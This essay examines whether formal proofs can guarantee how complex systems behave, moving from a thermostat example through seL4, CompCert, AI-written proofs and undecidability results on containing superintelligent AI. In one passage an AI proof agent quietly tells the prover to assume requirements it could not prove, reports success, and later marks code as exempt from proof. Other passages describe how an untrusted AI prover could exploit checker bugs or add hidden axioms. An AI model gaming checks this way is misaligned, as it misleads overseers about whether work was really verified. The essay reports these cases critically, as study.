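# Can Theorems Be Proved About How Complex Computing Systems Behave in the Real World?

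## What would count as a proof about a system's behaviour?

Formal verification is a branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to show that a model of a system meets a stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and computer scientists have applied it to operating-system kernels and compilers. Since the mid-2000s, some researchers have hoped to extend it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Others doubt that today's mathematics can prove anything substantial about such a machine once it acts in an open environment, where nobody can list in advance all the objects, agents and events it might encounter.

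*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes three inputs to a verification tool: a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and a property, φ. The environment model is a mathematical description of everything outside the system on which the proof relies. Engineers call φ the specification, which is the requirement written in a formal language. The statements in dispute all claim that S, running in E, satisfies φ. Such a claim covers every behaviour that the model of E allows, however unlikely, where a behaviour is a whole history of the system running, possibly without end. The tool returns a yes or a no, and with a no it usually returns a counterexample, which is one particular run in which the system breaks the requirement.

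Requirements come in two basic kinds. A safety property holds if something never happens, such as two trains occupying the same stretch of track. A finite record of the system's behaviour is enough to show a violation. A liveness property holds if something eventually happens, such as every waiting train getting a green signal. No finite record can refute a liveness property, because the signal might still change after the record stops.

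The two main ways to get a proof are model checking and theorem proving. In model checking, a program searches every state the model can reach for a violation. In theorem proving, a person, a program or both together build a derivation from axioms, and a computer can check each step. A method is sound if it never certifies a system that breaks the requirement, and complete if it certifies every system that meets it. Either property is easy to achieve without the other, since a tool that rejects every system is sound and one that approves every system is complete.

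### A thermostat, with the proof

For example, a thermostat might act once a minute, turning the heater on if the room is below 19 degrees, turning it off if the room is above 21, and otherwise leaving it as it was. That rule is S. The environment model E is a crude description of the room in which the temperature rises by 0.1 to 0.5 degrees each minute if the heater is on and falls by 0.1 to 0.5 degrees if it is off. The specification φ is that a room that starts between 18.5 and 21.5 degrees stays in that range at every later reading.

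The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false. Here the invariant is simply "the temperature is between 18.5 and 21.5". Suppose it is true at some reading. Then one of these cases applies:

| Reading now | Heater for the next minute | Next reading |
|---|---|---|
| 18.5 or more, but below 19 | on | at least 18.6, below 19.5 |
| 19 to 21 | on or off, as before | at least 18.5, at most 21.5 |
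| above 21, up to 21.5 | off | above 20.5, at most 21.4 |

The rows cover the whole band, and each leads back into it, so by induction the invariant holds at every later reading.

Unlike a proof, which covers all the behaviours of a model, a test samples a few behaviours of the real system. Suppose an engineer runs the thermostat in a room that happens to warm and cool by exactly 0.3 degrees a minute, starting at 20 with the heater off. The readings swing between 18.8 and 21.2, and would keep doing so for a year. The engineer might conclude that the room never drops below 18.8, but the model allows it to reach 18.5. If the room is at exactly 19.0 with the heater off, the rule leaves the heater off, and the temperature can then fall by 0.5.

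If temperatures came only in tenths of a degree, a model checker could prove the same result by checking every state. The band would contain 31 temperatures and the heater has two settings, so there would be 62 states to check. The invariant argument also covers all the temperatures between the tenths.

Proving liveness also requires a minimum rate of cooling. With the heater off, the temperature falls by at least 0.1 degrees a minute, so even from 21.5 degrees it must drop below 19 within 26 minutes, and the heater comes on. If the model allowed a fall of zero, the safety proof would still hold, but the room could stay at 20 degrees for ever with the heater off.

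Now suppose somebody opens a window in winter, and the room loses 0.3 degrees a minute whether or not the heater is on. The temperature falls from 20 degrees to 18.8 in four minutes, and the heater comes on. Two minutes later the room is at 18.2 degrees and still cooling. The theorem is still true, because it applies only to rooms that warm up when the heater is on.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, state this conditional explicitly: if the environment meets the assumptions, the behaviour meets the requirements. A verified agent can therefore fail because an assumption is false, as with the window. It can also meet its formal requirement and still do something nobody wanted. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container onto the floor and cleans up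 the same dirt again.

If the model accounts for the open window by letting the temperature change by any amount from −0.5 to +0.5 while the heater is on, the claim is false, and the cold night is the counterexample. The engineer then needs a stronger heater, a weaker claim or a way to keep the window shut.

Widening a model is nonetheless a standard technique. An over-approximation includes every real behaviour and some impossible ones, so a property proved for all its behaviours also holds for the real system. The rates of 0.1 to 0.5 already over-approximate a room that always moves by 0.3. An over-approximation can also produce false alarms, because a counterexample may be a run that could never occur. Seshia and colleagues expect so many false alarms for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic that the verification would be useless in practice.

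Cryptographers have had the same trouble with the word "provable". *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, describes several cases. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that anyone who could efficiently decrypt his cipher could also factor large numbers, which mathematicians assume, but have not proved, to be hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the cipher much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen message. Rabin had left such an attacker out of the environment his proof assumed. Boldyreva and colleagues published a signature scheme in 2007 with a four-page proof that contained a mistake, and two years later other researchers showed how to break the scheme. Checking a proof by machine helps catch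 mistakes in the derivation, but it can't detect that the proof has left out an attacker.

A theorem can also be true but worthless. An unplugged thermostat satisfies "the heater never pushes the room above 21.5". Seshia and colleagues suggest that it should be straightforward to write the requirement that a car keep a minimum distance from every object while in motion, but a car that never moves satisfies it. The assumptions can also contain the conclusion ("in any room that stays between 18.5 and 21.5 degrees..."). If they contradict each other, the model has no behaviours, so every requirement is true of it. A nontrivial behavioural theorem is a proved statement about what a useful system does in its environment. A system that does nothing must not satisfy it, and its assumptions must not contain its conclusion. The thermostat theorem meets this definition in a small way, because the room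 leaves the band within 31 minutes if the thermostat is unplugged, and the assumptions concern rates of heating and cooling, not the band itself.

### Where the doubt about AI comes from

The hope of proving things about AGI owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, who introduced the term "Friendly AI" for advanced AGI that acts with human benefit in mind. He was particularly worried about a machine that rewrites its own code. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) imagine such a machine making a million changes in a row, every one of which must avoid catastrophe. Testing looked inadequate because if each change independently carries a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

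Proofs do not lose reliability in that way. In a 2005 mailing-list comment reprinted by MIRI, Yudkowsky observed that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, used computer chips as the precedent. Engineers and programs together can prove a chip correct when neither could alone, and an AI modifying itself could perhaps combine both abilities.

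Yudkowsky hoped to prove something narrower than the phrase "provably Friendly" suggests. He and his colleagues say that nobody can guarantee the final outcome of an agent's interactions with its environment, but they think it may be possible to guarantee what the agent is trying to do. For example, someone inspecting Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could not learn that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but might learn that it searches for winning positions. MIRI similarly suggested later that Yudkowsky had probably meant proofs about an AGI's internal structure, not about its behaviour in the physical world, though it conceded that some of his phrases from 2008 encouraged the second reading.

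A theorem about what a program is *trying* to do is easier to prove than one about its effects in the world, since code runs on a chip that is almost perfectly predictable. But someone must still define "trying" in a formula, and the theorem wouldn't prove that good aims lead to good results.

Loosemore (2006) raised an objection on a mailing list on 26 August 2006, five days before the date on the draft of Yudkowsky's paper. The post, in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, argued that a working AGI would probably be a complex adaptive system, in which many interacting parts change their behaviour in response to one another and produce overall patterns that nobody can derive from the rules for the parts. He wrote that absolute guarantees of friendliness would be impossible for such a system. He offered this as a strong indication and allowed that it might turn out otherwise.

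The best-known critic is Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer. Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Corrigendum* (2015) lists a 2006 paper of his on the limits that the world's complexity imposes on "AI friendliness". In October 2010 he published a blog post against what he called the "Scary Idea" of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of Friendliness would almost certainly kill everyone. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he said that the post still reflected his basic opinion and complained that the institute had never written out a rigorous argument. He did not insist on a mathematical argument, which he thought might not be feasible with current mathematics. This concession is fair, and it weakens confident claims of safety as well as confident claims of doom.

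In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) describe obstacles to a proof of friendliness that match the form "S in E satisfies φ" fairly well. A proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. The goal, φ, has no formal statement, and moral philosophers have struggled for a long time to formalise human morality. The environment, E, has no formal statement either. A proof that held in every environment may not be achievable, and a proof that depended on the physical world would need a formal description of that world, but physics lacks a complete and consistent theory.

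In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel gives an example of the missing mathematics. The standard arguments that probability theory is the right way to reason under uncertainty assume far more computing power than any real machine has, and no theorem identifies the best way to reason when computing power is very limited. He has also conjectured that efficient intelligence is inherently unpredictable, which would make this gap permanent.

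The remark about physics seems the weakest of these points. The thermostat proof uses only bounds on how fast a room warms and cools, not thermodynamics, and such bounds can be right even when the underlying theory is incomplete or unknown. Goertzel and Pitt could fairly say that nobody had such bounds for an AGI among people. They called the challenges "possibly insurmountable" but did not claim to have proved anything impossible. They said that they would love to be wrong, and turned to ways of improving the odds.

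Despite the objections, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that building AGI to provably satisfy human requirements will soon be technically feasible. They expect advanced AI to do much of the verification, with help from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. They go further than MIRI did by calling this approach the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI.

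### What "cannot be proved" can mean

People on both sides say that this or that "cannot be proved", and they use the phrase for situations that have little in common. (Leave aside claims that are simply false. A counterexample disposes of those.)

Saying that a behaviour cannot be proved may mean that no general method exists for proving it. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually halt. Logicians call such questions undecidable. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AGI, with results for program verification, planning and graph reachability. The paper uses strict mathematical definitions of safety and trust, and notes that real deployments might use other, more practical ones. Results of this kind rule out a procedure that gets every case right, but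 they leave individual cases open. The thermostat's behaviour, for example, was proved with a three-row table, and engineers can choose which system to build.

Or it may mean that the proof is too large to find. In the 2005 comment that MIRI quotes, Yudkowsky says that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct unaided in the age of the universe, but that machine-verified proofs become possible once people supply the right intermediate steps. Ten rooms with thermostats, for example, each with 62 states, have about 8 × 10¹⁷ combined states, far too many to check one by one. But if the rooms don't heat each other, the same three rows work for each of them, and the proof for ten rooms is hardly longer than the proof for one. Insight or better tools sometimes make a proof small enough to find, but nobody can tell beforehand whether they will.

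The last possibility is that nobody can yet state the claim mathematically. "This AGI will be good for people" is not a formula, so it can be neither proved nor disproved. Goertzel and Pitt's worries about the goal and the environment belong here. A faster theorem prover would not help without a good definition, and a poor definition produces a theorem about something else, as with the vacuum cleaner and its dirt. Pessimists would also need a mathematical definition of friendliness to prove that no AGI could be provably friendly.

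## What has formal verification proved so far, and on what assumptions?

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has full control of the hardware, so a single bug can do any amount of damage. The designers of seL4 kept it small by moving device drivers and most other services into ordinary programs that run on top of it. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a proof that covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C.

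The proof compares the C code with an abstract specification, which defines what each kernel operation does but leaves open how. For example, when the processor becomes free, the specification lets the kernel run any task that is ready, while the C code searches a set of queues in order of priority. The proof establishes that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow, a relation called refinement.

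To prove it, the team defined what it means for a state of the C code to match a state of the specification. They then showed that if two states match and the C code takes a step, the specification allows a step that leads to matching states again. The rest of the proof is by induction, as with the thermostat. Finding and proving invariants, such as "no two objects overlap in memory", took 80% of the effort in the larger of the proof's two stages, because every operation in the kernel has to preserve every invariant.

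The theorem implies that the kernel never overruns a buffer or follows a null pointer, and that it completes every request a program makes. It doesn't imply that seL4 is secure for every purpose. Klein and colleagues point out that "secure" would first need a formal definition, which would depend on the application.

The kernel's environment consists mainly of the programs that run on it, and nobody can list those in advance. The team modelled a program as something that may change any memory it has access to, in any way. This over-approximation covers buggy and malicious programs as well as good ones. Such a crude model was enough because the processor, under the kernel's control, blocks access to everything else. The theorem would also cover an AGI running as an ordinary program on seL4, however clever it was. The AGI could still misuse whatever access its owners had given it, or look for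 a false assumption in the proof.

The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and libraries. The team expected a second kernel to take six person-years. One stage of the proof, which compared the C code with an intermediate specification, exposed 160 bugs, 16 of which were also caught by testing, early use and automatic code analysis.

Changing a verified kernel can also take a lot of work. When the team added a system call that batches existing ones, adjusting the proof took less than a week. Another improvement changed less than 5% of the code but broke invariants that the rest of the proof relied on, and the repair took about a person-year. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports more than a million lines of proof, which have to be updated as the kernel changes.

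The designers had also made seL4 easier to verify. The verified version ran on a single processor, kept interrupts off most of the time the kernel was running, and avoided features of C that complicate proofs. So the result did not show that a kernel written without proofs in mind could be verified.

Klein and colleagues assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors by using an automatic tool to check the compiled machine code against the C. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, including one about devices that write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty driver for such a device could overwrite the kernel.

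### Compilers, circuits and aircraft

CompCert is a verified compiler for C that also optimises programs, rearranging them to make them faster. Its theorem is that the machine code it produces behaves only in ways that the source program allows. The theorem assumes that the formal descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions are right. It does not rule out mistakes in the source program, which CompCert will translate faithfully. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, a proof assistant (a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them).

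Outside researchers have also tested CompCert with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to expose compiler bugs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* quotes them as finding bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tried. After about six CPU-years of testing, they had found no case in which the 2011 development version of CompCert produced wrong code. This is stronger evidence than a clean record in ordinary use, because the testers were looking for failures and knew how to find them in similar software.

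Chip designers work from an easier specification. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3 × 10³⁸, so nobody can test them all. But addition has an exact definition. A designer can write a logical formula that is true for exactly the inputs where the circuit and the definition disagree, and give it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the circuit adds correctly for every input. Tegmark and Omohundro note that designers were routinely using solvers to check chips by 2000. The environment model is almost empty, since the inputs can be any two numbers. The proof does assume that the finished silicon behaves like the logical design.

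Aircraft need a model of motion. Computer scientists use what they call a hybrid system, in which software makes decisions at separate moments and physical quantities change continuously in between. Researchers have applied hybrid-system proofs to ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and advises them to climb or descend. (Some versions use a neural network, which calls for other methods.)

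A much simplified example shows what such a theorem looks like. Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same height, and the software advises one pilot to climb. In the environment model, this pilot responds within 5 seconds, accelerates upwards by at least 2.5 metres per second each second until the aircraft is climbing at 7.5 metres per second, and then climbs at least that fast. The other aircraft stays level. The requirement is that the two aircraft pass each other at least 30 metres apart vertically.

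In the worst case the pilot waits the full 5 seconds. Reaching the climbing speed takes 3 more seconds, during which the aircraft climbs 11.25 metres, and climbing the remaining 18.75 metres takes 2.5 seconds. So advice is always early enough if it comes at least 10.5 seconds before the aircraft would meet. This behavioural theorem covers infinitely many flight paths. It is nontrivial because the aircraft would collide without the advice, and none of the assumptions is about the distance between them.

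How early the advice must come also depends heavily on the other pilot. If the model lets the other aircraft climb at up to 2.5 metres per second, the advice has to come 15.75 seconds ahead. If the other aircraft may climb at up to 7.5 metres per second, no warning is early enough, because there is always some rate of climb at which the two still meet. The engineer must then give both pilots coordinated advice, or assume that the other pilot will not climb that fast. Engineers can at least measure bounds on acceleration, but people dispute how much of the physical world can be described that well.

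### Where verified software has failed

The seL4 Foundation, which promotes the seL4 kernel and so isn't neutral, reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the kernel's verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009. It also reports that people found small defects over the same period in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the parts that rest on assumptions about the hardware and the compiler.

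The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a serious flaw in the seL4 kernel. Processors keep copies of recently used data in fast memory called a cache. On some 32-bit Arm processors, a program with enough permissions could crash the kernel by requesting cache maintenance for a piece of memory it had already disconnected. The kernel didn't check for this, and the processor then raised a fault that brought the system down. Every earlier version had the flaw, including versions with a proof that the kernel never crashes. The theorem was still true, because its assumptions included correct cache maintenance.

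The same release fixed a bug in which the kernel failed to save a register properly when switching between tasks, so that one task could overwrite another's value. The proofs had assumed that this code was correct, too. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the developers then audited the parts of verified configurations that the proofs don't cover. An attacker who knew about the proofs would search those parts too. The AI company Anthropic reported a number of the issues that the next release fixed.

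Timing is a harder problem than a missing check. A program can sometimes learn another program's secrets by measuring how long its own operations take. If the other program has pushed the first program's data out of a shared cache, fetching that data again is slow, and the pattern of slow and fast fetches reveals which addresses the other program used. Security researchers call this a side channel. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, disclosed in 2018, used these timing differences to read memory that processors were supposed to keep private.

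There is a proof that seL4 keeps programs from learning each other's information without permission. But the seL4 Foundation acknowledges that the hardware model leaves out some channels through which information can travel, and that the proof doesn't cover timing. The model doesn't represent how long operations take. In a September 2026 talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison still listed a proof that seL4 blocks timing channels among the next steps.

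"Verified" is therefore a poor summary of what a user gets. The proof rules out bugs in 7,500 lines of C, so any that remain must come from a much smaller set of assumptions, which people can examine one by one. That is a large improvement for a hospital or an aircraft manufacturer, but it is less reassuring against an attacker who can search for a long time and needs to find only one false assumption.

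### What can be verified in 2026

In *Formal Verification of Complex Software Systems*, Beckert, Denninger and colleagues (2023) called it an open question how to verify a complete system, with its kernel, drivers, services and applications. They also found that formal verification of software had never been widely used in industry. Verifying small complete systems has since become possible, largely because AI agents now write the proofs.

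In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines that was not designed for verification. xv6 runs on several processor cores at once and accepts interrupts while kernel code is running, both of which the seL4 team had avoided. They modelled the processor below the level of single instructions, along with memory, devices and power failures that can happen at any moment. Their proof starts from the compiled bytes and covers the start-up code, so it does not assume that the compiler is correct or that the kernel starts correctly.

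The theorem describes what appears on the screen. If the user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages in reply. This must hold however the cores interleave their work and no matter when the power fails. The theorem covers the command-line programs as well as the kernel. If the user runs an unverified program in a sandbox, the theorem allows any output until the next restart, but the kernel stays intact.

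This theorem states a safety property, so a computer that never printed anything would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich answer that anyone can run the system and see it print. Running it shows that the theorem isn't empty, but only a liveness proof, which they have not yet done, would show that the system replies every time.

The project took 102 days, including the time to build the underlying framework, and produced 1.6 million lines of proof. That is about 240 lines of proof for each line of the kernel, compared with about 27 for seL4, though the xv6 proof covers the hardware in far more detail. The project exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal model of the RISC-V processor, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich had taken from the organisation that maintains the RISC-V standard. A theorem that relies on a faulty processor model may not hold for real processors.

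Other projects have been even faster. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes an engine that translates JavaScript into machine code while the program runs, with a proof that extends down to the machine code. One researcher guided AI agents for four weeks, and the first version, including its proof, took about ten working days. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports that one person directing a few agents went from application code to a processor design ready for manufacture in five weeks.

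These accounts come from the people who did the work. Outsiders can rerun the proof checker where the files are public, as they are for xv6, so they could easily expose a false claim to have proved a theorem. It takes much longer to judge whether the theorem means what its authors think it means.

How large a program anyone can verify depends on what they want to prove. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes 77,700 lines of security software, mostly written by AI agents, in a language designed for verification. For most of the modules, the proof shows only that the code will not hit a run-time error such as an overflow. For some of the simpler pieces, such as hash functions, Philipp also proved that the code computes the right answer.

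Some verified code is in commercial use. Amazon runs SampCert, which generates the random noise for differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics without revealing whether any one person is in the data. SampCert's proof is more than 12,000 lines long, according to the Lean proof assistant project (Lean, 2026). Amazon still has to trust the tool that turns the verified source code into the program it runs.

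Unverified code is growing faster. Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, points out in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that AI agents built a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. In February 2026 he thought AI could not yet prove such a compiler correct. That limit may not last long, given what agents did with xv6 later that year. But nobody has yet verified anything like a full commercial operating system.

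### Trusting a proof from an untrusted prover

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted much of this in 2023. They divide making a verified program into four jobs: finding the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. People had managed the last two for seL4 only with enormous effort. If AI could do them quickly, verified software would become cheap enough for banks, power grids and laboratories. Computers could then run only programs that came with a proof of safety, an idea George Necula introduced in 1998 as proof-carrying code.

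The argument that it is safe to let an untrusted AI supply the proof is that checking a proof is easier than finding one and doesn't require trusting its source. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work. If a stranger suggests 83 and 97, one multiplication shows whether the answer is correct, regardless of the stranger's honesty or how the stranger found the numbers.

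A proof checker tests each step of a formal proof against a few fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. It doesn't have to analyze the proof's strategy. Finding a proof can be extremely hard because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but the time needed to check one grows only in proportion to its length. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for a system called Metamath that can check proofs in all of standard mathematics.

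People need to trust only the proof checker, which is small enough to read, and the statement of the theorem, not the prover. A hostile AI prover could still get a false claim accepted by exploiting a bug in the checker, so it helps to run several checkers written by different people. It could also slip in an extra axiom, or prove a theorem that reads like the one people wanted but means something else.

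Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a computer-checked proof of the theorem, completed in August 2026. The company reports that its Claude model produced the proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof is 13 million lines long, and nobody will read it all. Anthropic states that it uses only three standard axioms and was tested with two independent checkers.

Success rates on benchmarks also rose quickly. In DafnyBench, a model must add the hints that a verifier needs to prove a given program correct. The best model solved 68% of the problems in June 2024 and 89% about a year later, according to *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). The paper also reports results on the harder task of writing both the code and the proof from a formal specification. Models succeeded in 82.2% of cases in Dafny, a language in which automatic solvers do much of the proving, but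 in only 26.8% in Lean, where the model had to supply more of the proof itself.

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports higher scores in mathematics, with the leading systems above 90% on miniF2F, a set of olympiad-level problems. The low figure for Lean programs is also out of date as a guide to what agents can do, since *SafeJIT* used Lean for its models and proofs a year later. However, most benchmark problems are small, and published projects are mostly the ones that worked. Philipp's account does include a failure. The agents finished every module they attempted and gave up only on proving that P ≠ NP, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

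Philipp also gives the clearest figures for time and money. Three of the modules together took about 16 hours of human supervision and €150 in AI model fees. One of them, an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer needed about six weeks for a comparable version. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving but warns that the estimate rests on this single comparison.

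### What cheap proofs leave to people

Philipp's agents also wrote a version of SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a remote computer. The code put two values in the wrong order when calculating the encryption keys. The prover accepted everything, and the opening exchange with a computer running OpenSSH succeeded, but the first encrypted message failed because OpenSSH used the correct order. The specification did not include that order, so the proofs did not cover it.

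The FrodoKEM module had a similar fault. Its encoder used two bits per number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Published test data for the larger versions exposed the mistake, again after the prover had accepted the code. In both cases an ordinary test caught an error that the proof had missed, because the test came from people who had read the standard independently.

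An agent can also weaken what has to be proved. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some requirements, it inserted commands that told the prover to assume them, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp banned this, but the agent then began marking sections of code as exempt from proof. A simple rule can't forbid exemptions, because some code, such as the code that handles network connections, has to be exempt. A small checker catches bad reasoning by the agent, but someone still has to review what the agent has assumed.

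Even a correct theorem with no hidden assumptions may be weaker than it sounds. In his presentation *Lean* (2026), de Moura describes how an AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The theorem covers every compression setting and all data smaller than a gigabyte. But it doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, so a compressor and decompressor that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. It also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files that the compressor never produced, which would worry a security engineer most.

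Experts make such mistakes too. *VeriBench* (2026) reports that Sosso and colleagues found the Claude Code agent solved nearly all of the CLEVER benchmark, but also found bugs in benchmark specifications. The xv6 project still required a lot of human work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not inspect the proofs, but they designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

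Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep writing specifications, with AI helping to make sure that nothing is missing. They expect some specifications to be quite easy to write, such as one saying that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But proving this requires a model of every route into the computer, and the timing attacks show how a model can leave one out. There is much less evidence to support their confidence about specifications than their prediction about labour, which has held up well for small systems.

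AI agents make it practical to prove some of what earlier proofs assumed. The seL4 team left the assembly code, the start-up code and the details of the hardware out of its proof, and noted that further research could remove many such assumptions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to cover all three in a few months. If a model used in a proof turns out to be wrong, agents can also redo the proof with a better model. Without agents, a small change can take a person-year.

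The seL4 Foundation notes that every proof about a real system rests on assumptions about the physical world, which people must check by other means, and that a cosmic ray can change a bit in memory regardless of what has been proved. For a kernel, the last assumption is that the processor works as described, which its manufacturer built it to do. Tegmark and Omohundro also want DNA synthesis machines to refuse any order that lacks a proof of safety, but no AI could begin to search for that proof until someone had written a model of the human body and a formal definition of "safe".

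## Do the undecidability theorems rule such proofs out?

AI agents can now find proofs that would have taken people too much work to write, but Turing's theorem about halting applies to every prover, however capable. Several authors have used the theorem to argue that nobody can verify an advanced AI, or even contain one.

The halting problem is to say whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, since a program still running after a year might stop tomorrow or never. Turing proved that no method works in every case. Suppose a program D always gave the right answer, "halts" or "runs forever". We could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses D to find out whether that program halts when given its own code as input. If D's answer is "halts", G loops forever, and if the answer is "runs forever",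 G stops. When G is given its own code, it does the opposite of D's answer about it, so D is wrong, and no such D can exist.

Deciding which programs are safe is at least as hard as deciding which programs halt. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w and, if that run ends, opens a bank vault it must never open. The new program is safe exactly when M never halts on w. Anyone who could decide which programs are safe could therefore decide whether M halts on w by building the new program and checking whether it is safe. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

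Pérez-Acle (2026), in the preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody has proved or refuted. A program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens a vault if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. The code is short and clear, but nobody knows whether the program is safe, meaning that it will never open the vault. Pérez-Acle ran a version for a million steps, and it checked every even number up to 2,000,004 without opening the vault. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. A similar program for the false conjecture that every square is below one million opened the vault at step 1,001.

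In 1953 H. G. Rice showed that the same trick works for almost any question about behaviour. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how somebody wrote it. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. To see why, suppose that a program that does nothing lacks the property, and choose a program Q that has it. Build a program that silently runs M on w and, if that run ends, behaves exactly like Q. The new program has the property exactly when M halts on w. (If the program that does nothing has the property, choose a Q that lacks it.)

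Some questions about a program concern only its text and are easy to answer, such as whether it has fewer than a hundred lines or contains the instruction that opens the vault. A program without that instruction is safe, so checking for it shows that some programs are safe, although no check can correctly sort every program into safe and unsafe.

### What Gödel's theorem adds

Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 applies to proof systems, meaning sets of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. If such a system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, it can express statements that it can neither prove nor refute. So a particular program might be safe and still have no proof of safety in the system its designers use.

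Pérez-Acle shows how to build, for any sound system, a safe program that the system can't prove safe. The program searches through every possible proof in the system for a proof that this very program never opens the vault. (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code.) If it finds one, it opens the vault. Any such proof would therefore prove a false statement, which is impossible in a sound system. So the proof doesn't exist, the search never ends, and the vault stays closed. The program doesn't have to be large, since it is only a fixed amount longer than the system's proof checker.

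But the argument in the last paragraph is itself a proof that the program is safe. It assumes that the system is sound, which the system itself cannot prove. People who accept that assumption can add it as an axiom, and the stronger system then proves the program safe, although there is another evasive program that the stronger system cannot prove safe. "Unprovable" in Gödel's sense always means unprovable from particular axioms.

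### Theorems about agents

In the preprint *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) applies Rice's theorem to an agent that alternates between acting and perceiving its environment, which produces a history of actions and perceptions. A rulebook is a set of histories that count as good. It must forbid something, and an agent with a good history must always have a permitted next action. An agent passes if, after every good history, its next action keeps the history good whatever it perceives next. Jilk's theorem is that no general procedure can decide which agents pass.

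He calls the result unsurprising, and he is careful about its scope. It doesn't rule out a manual proof about a particular agent, and he notes that an agent that never acts is easy to verify. He worries instead about the labour, because the developers would need a new proof after every change to the code, and for an agent that learns, the proof would have to cover everything it might ever perceive. AI provers have made it much cheaper to redo a proof, so the first worry is weaker than it was in 2016. The second is as serious as ever. (Jilk also argues that rules about actions guarantee nothing about their outcomes in the physical world.)

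In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (preprint 2016, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues make the bolder claim that no computable strategy can contain a superintelligent machine. They define such a machine as a program that can simulate any other program, take the state of the world as input, and act on the world. Containing it means stopping it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and letting it run otherwise. Their argument uses the vault reduction, with "harm humans" as the forbidden act.

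This conclusion depends largely on the condition "lets it run otherwise". A strategy that always prevents the harm, but sometimes stops the machine when it would have been harmless, doesn't count as containment under this definition. It would still satisfy most people who wanted the vault kept shut. The seL4 kernel controls programs in roughly this way. It limits what every program can reach, even one that can simulate any other program, without having to predict what any of them will do.

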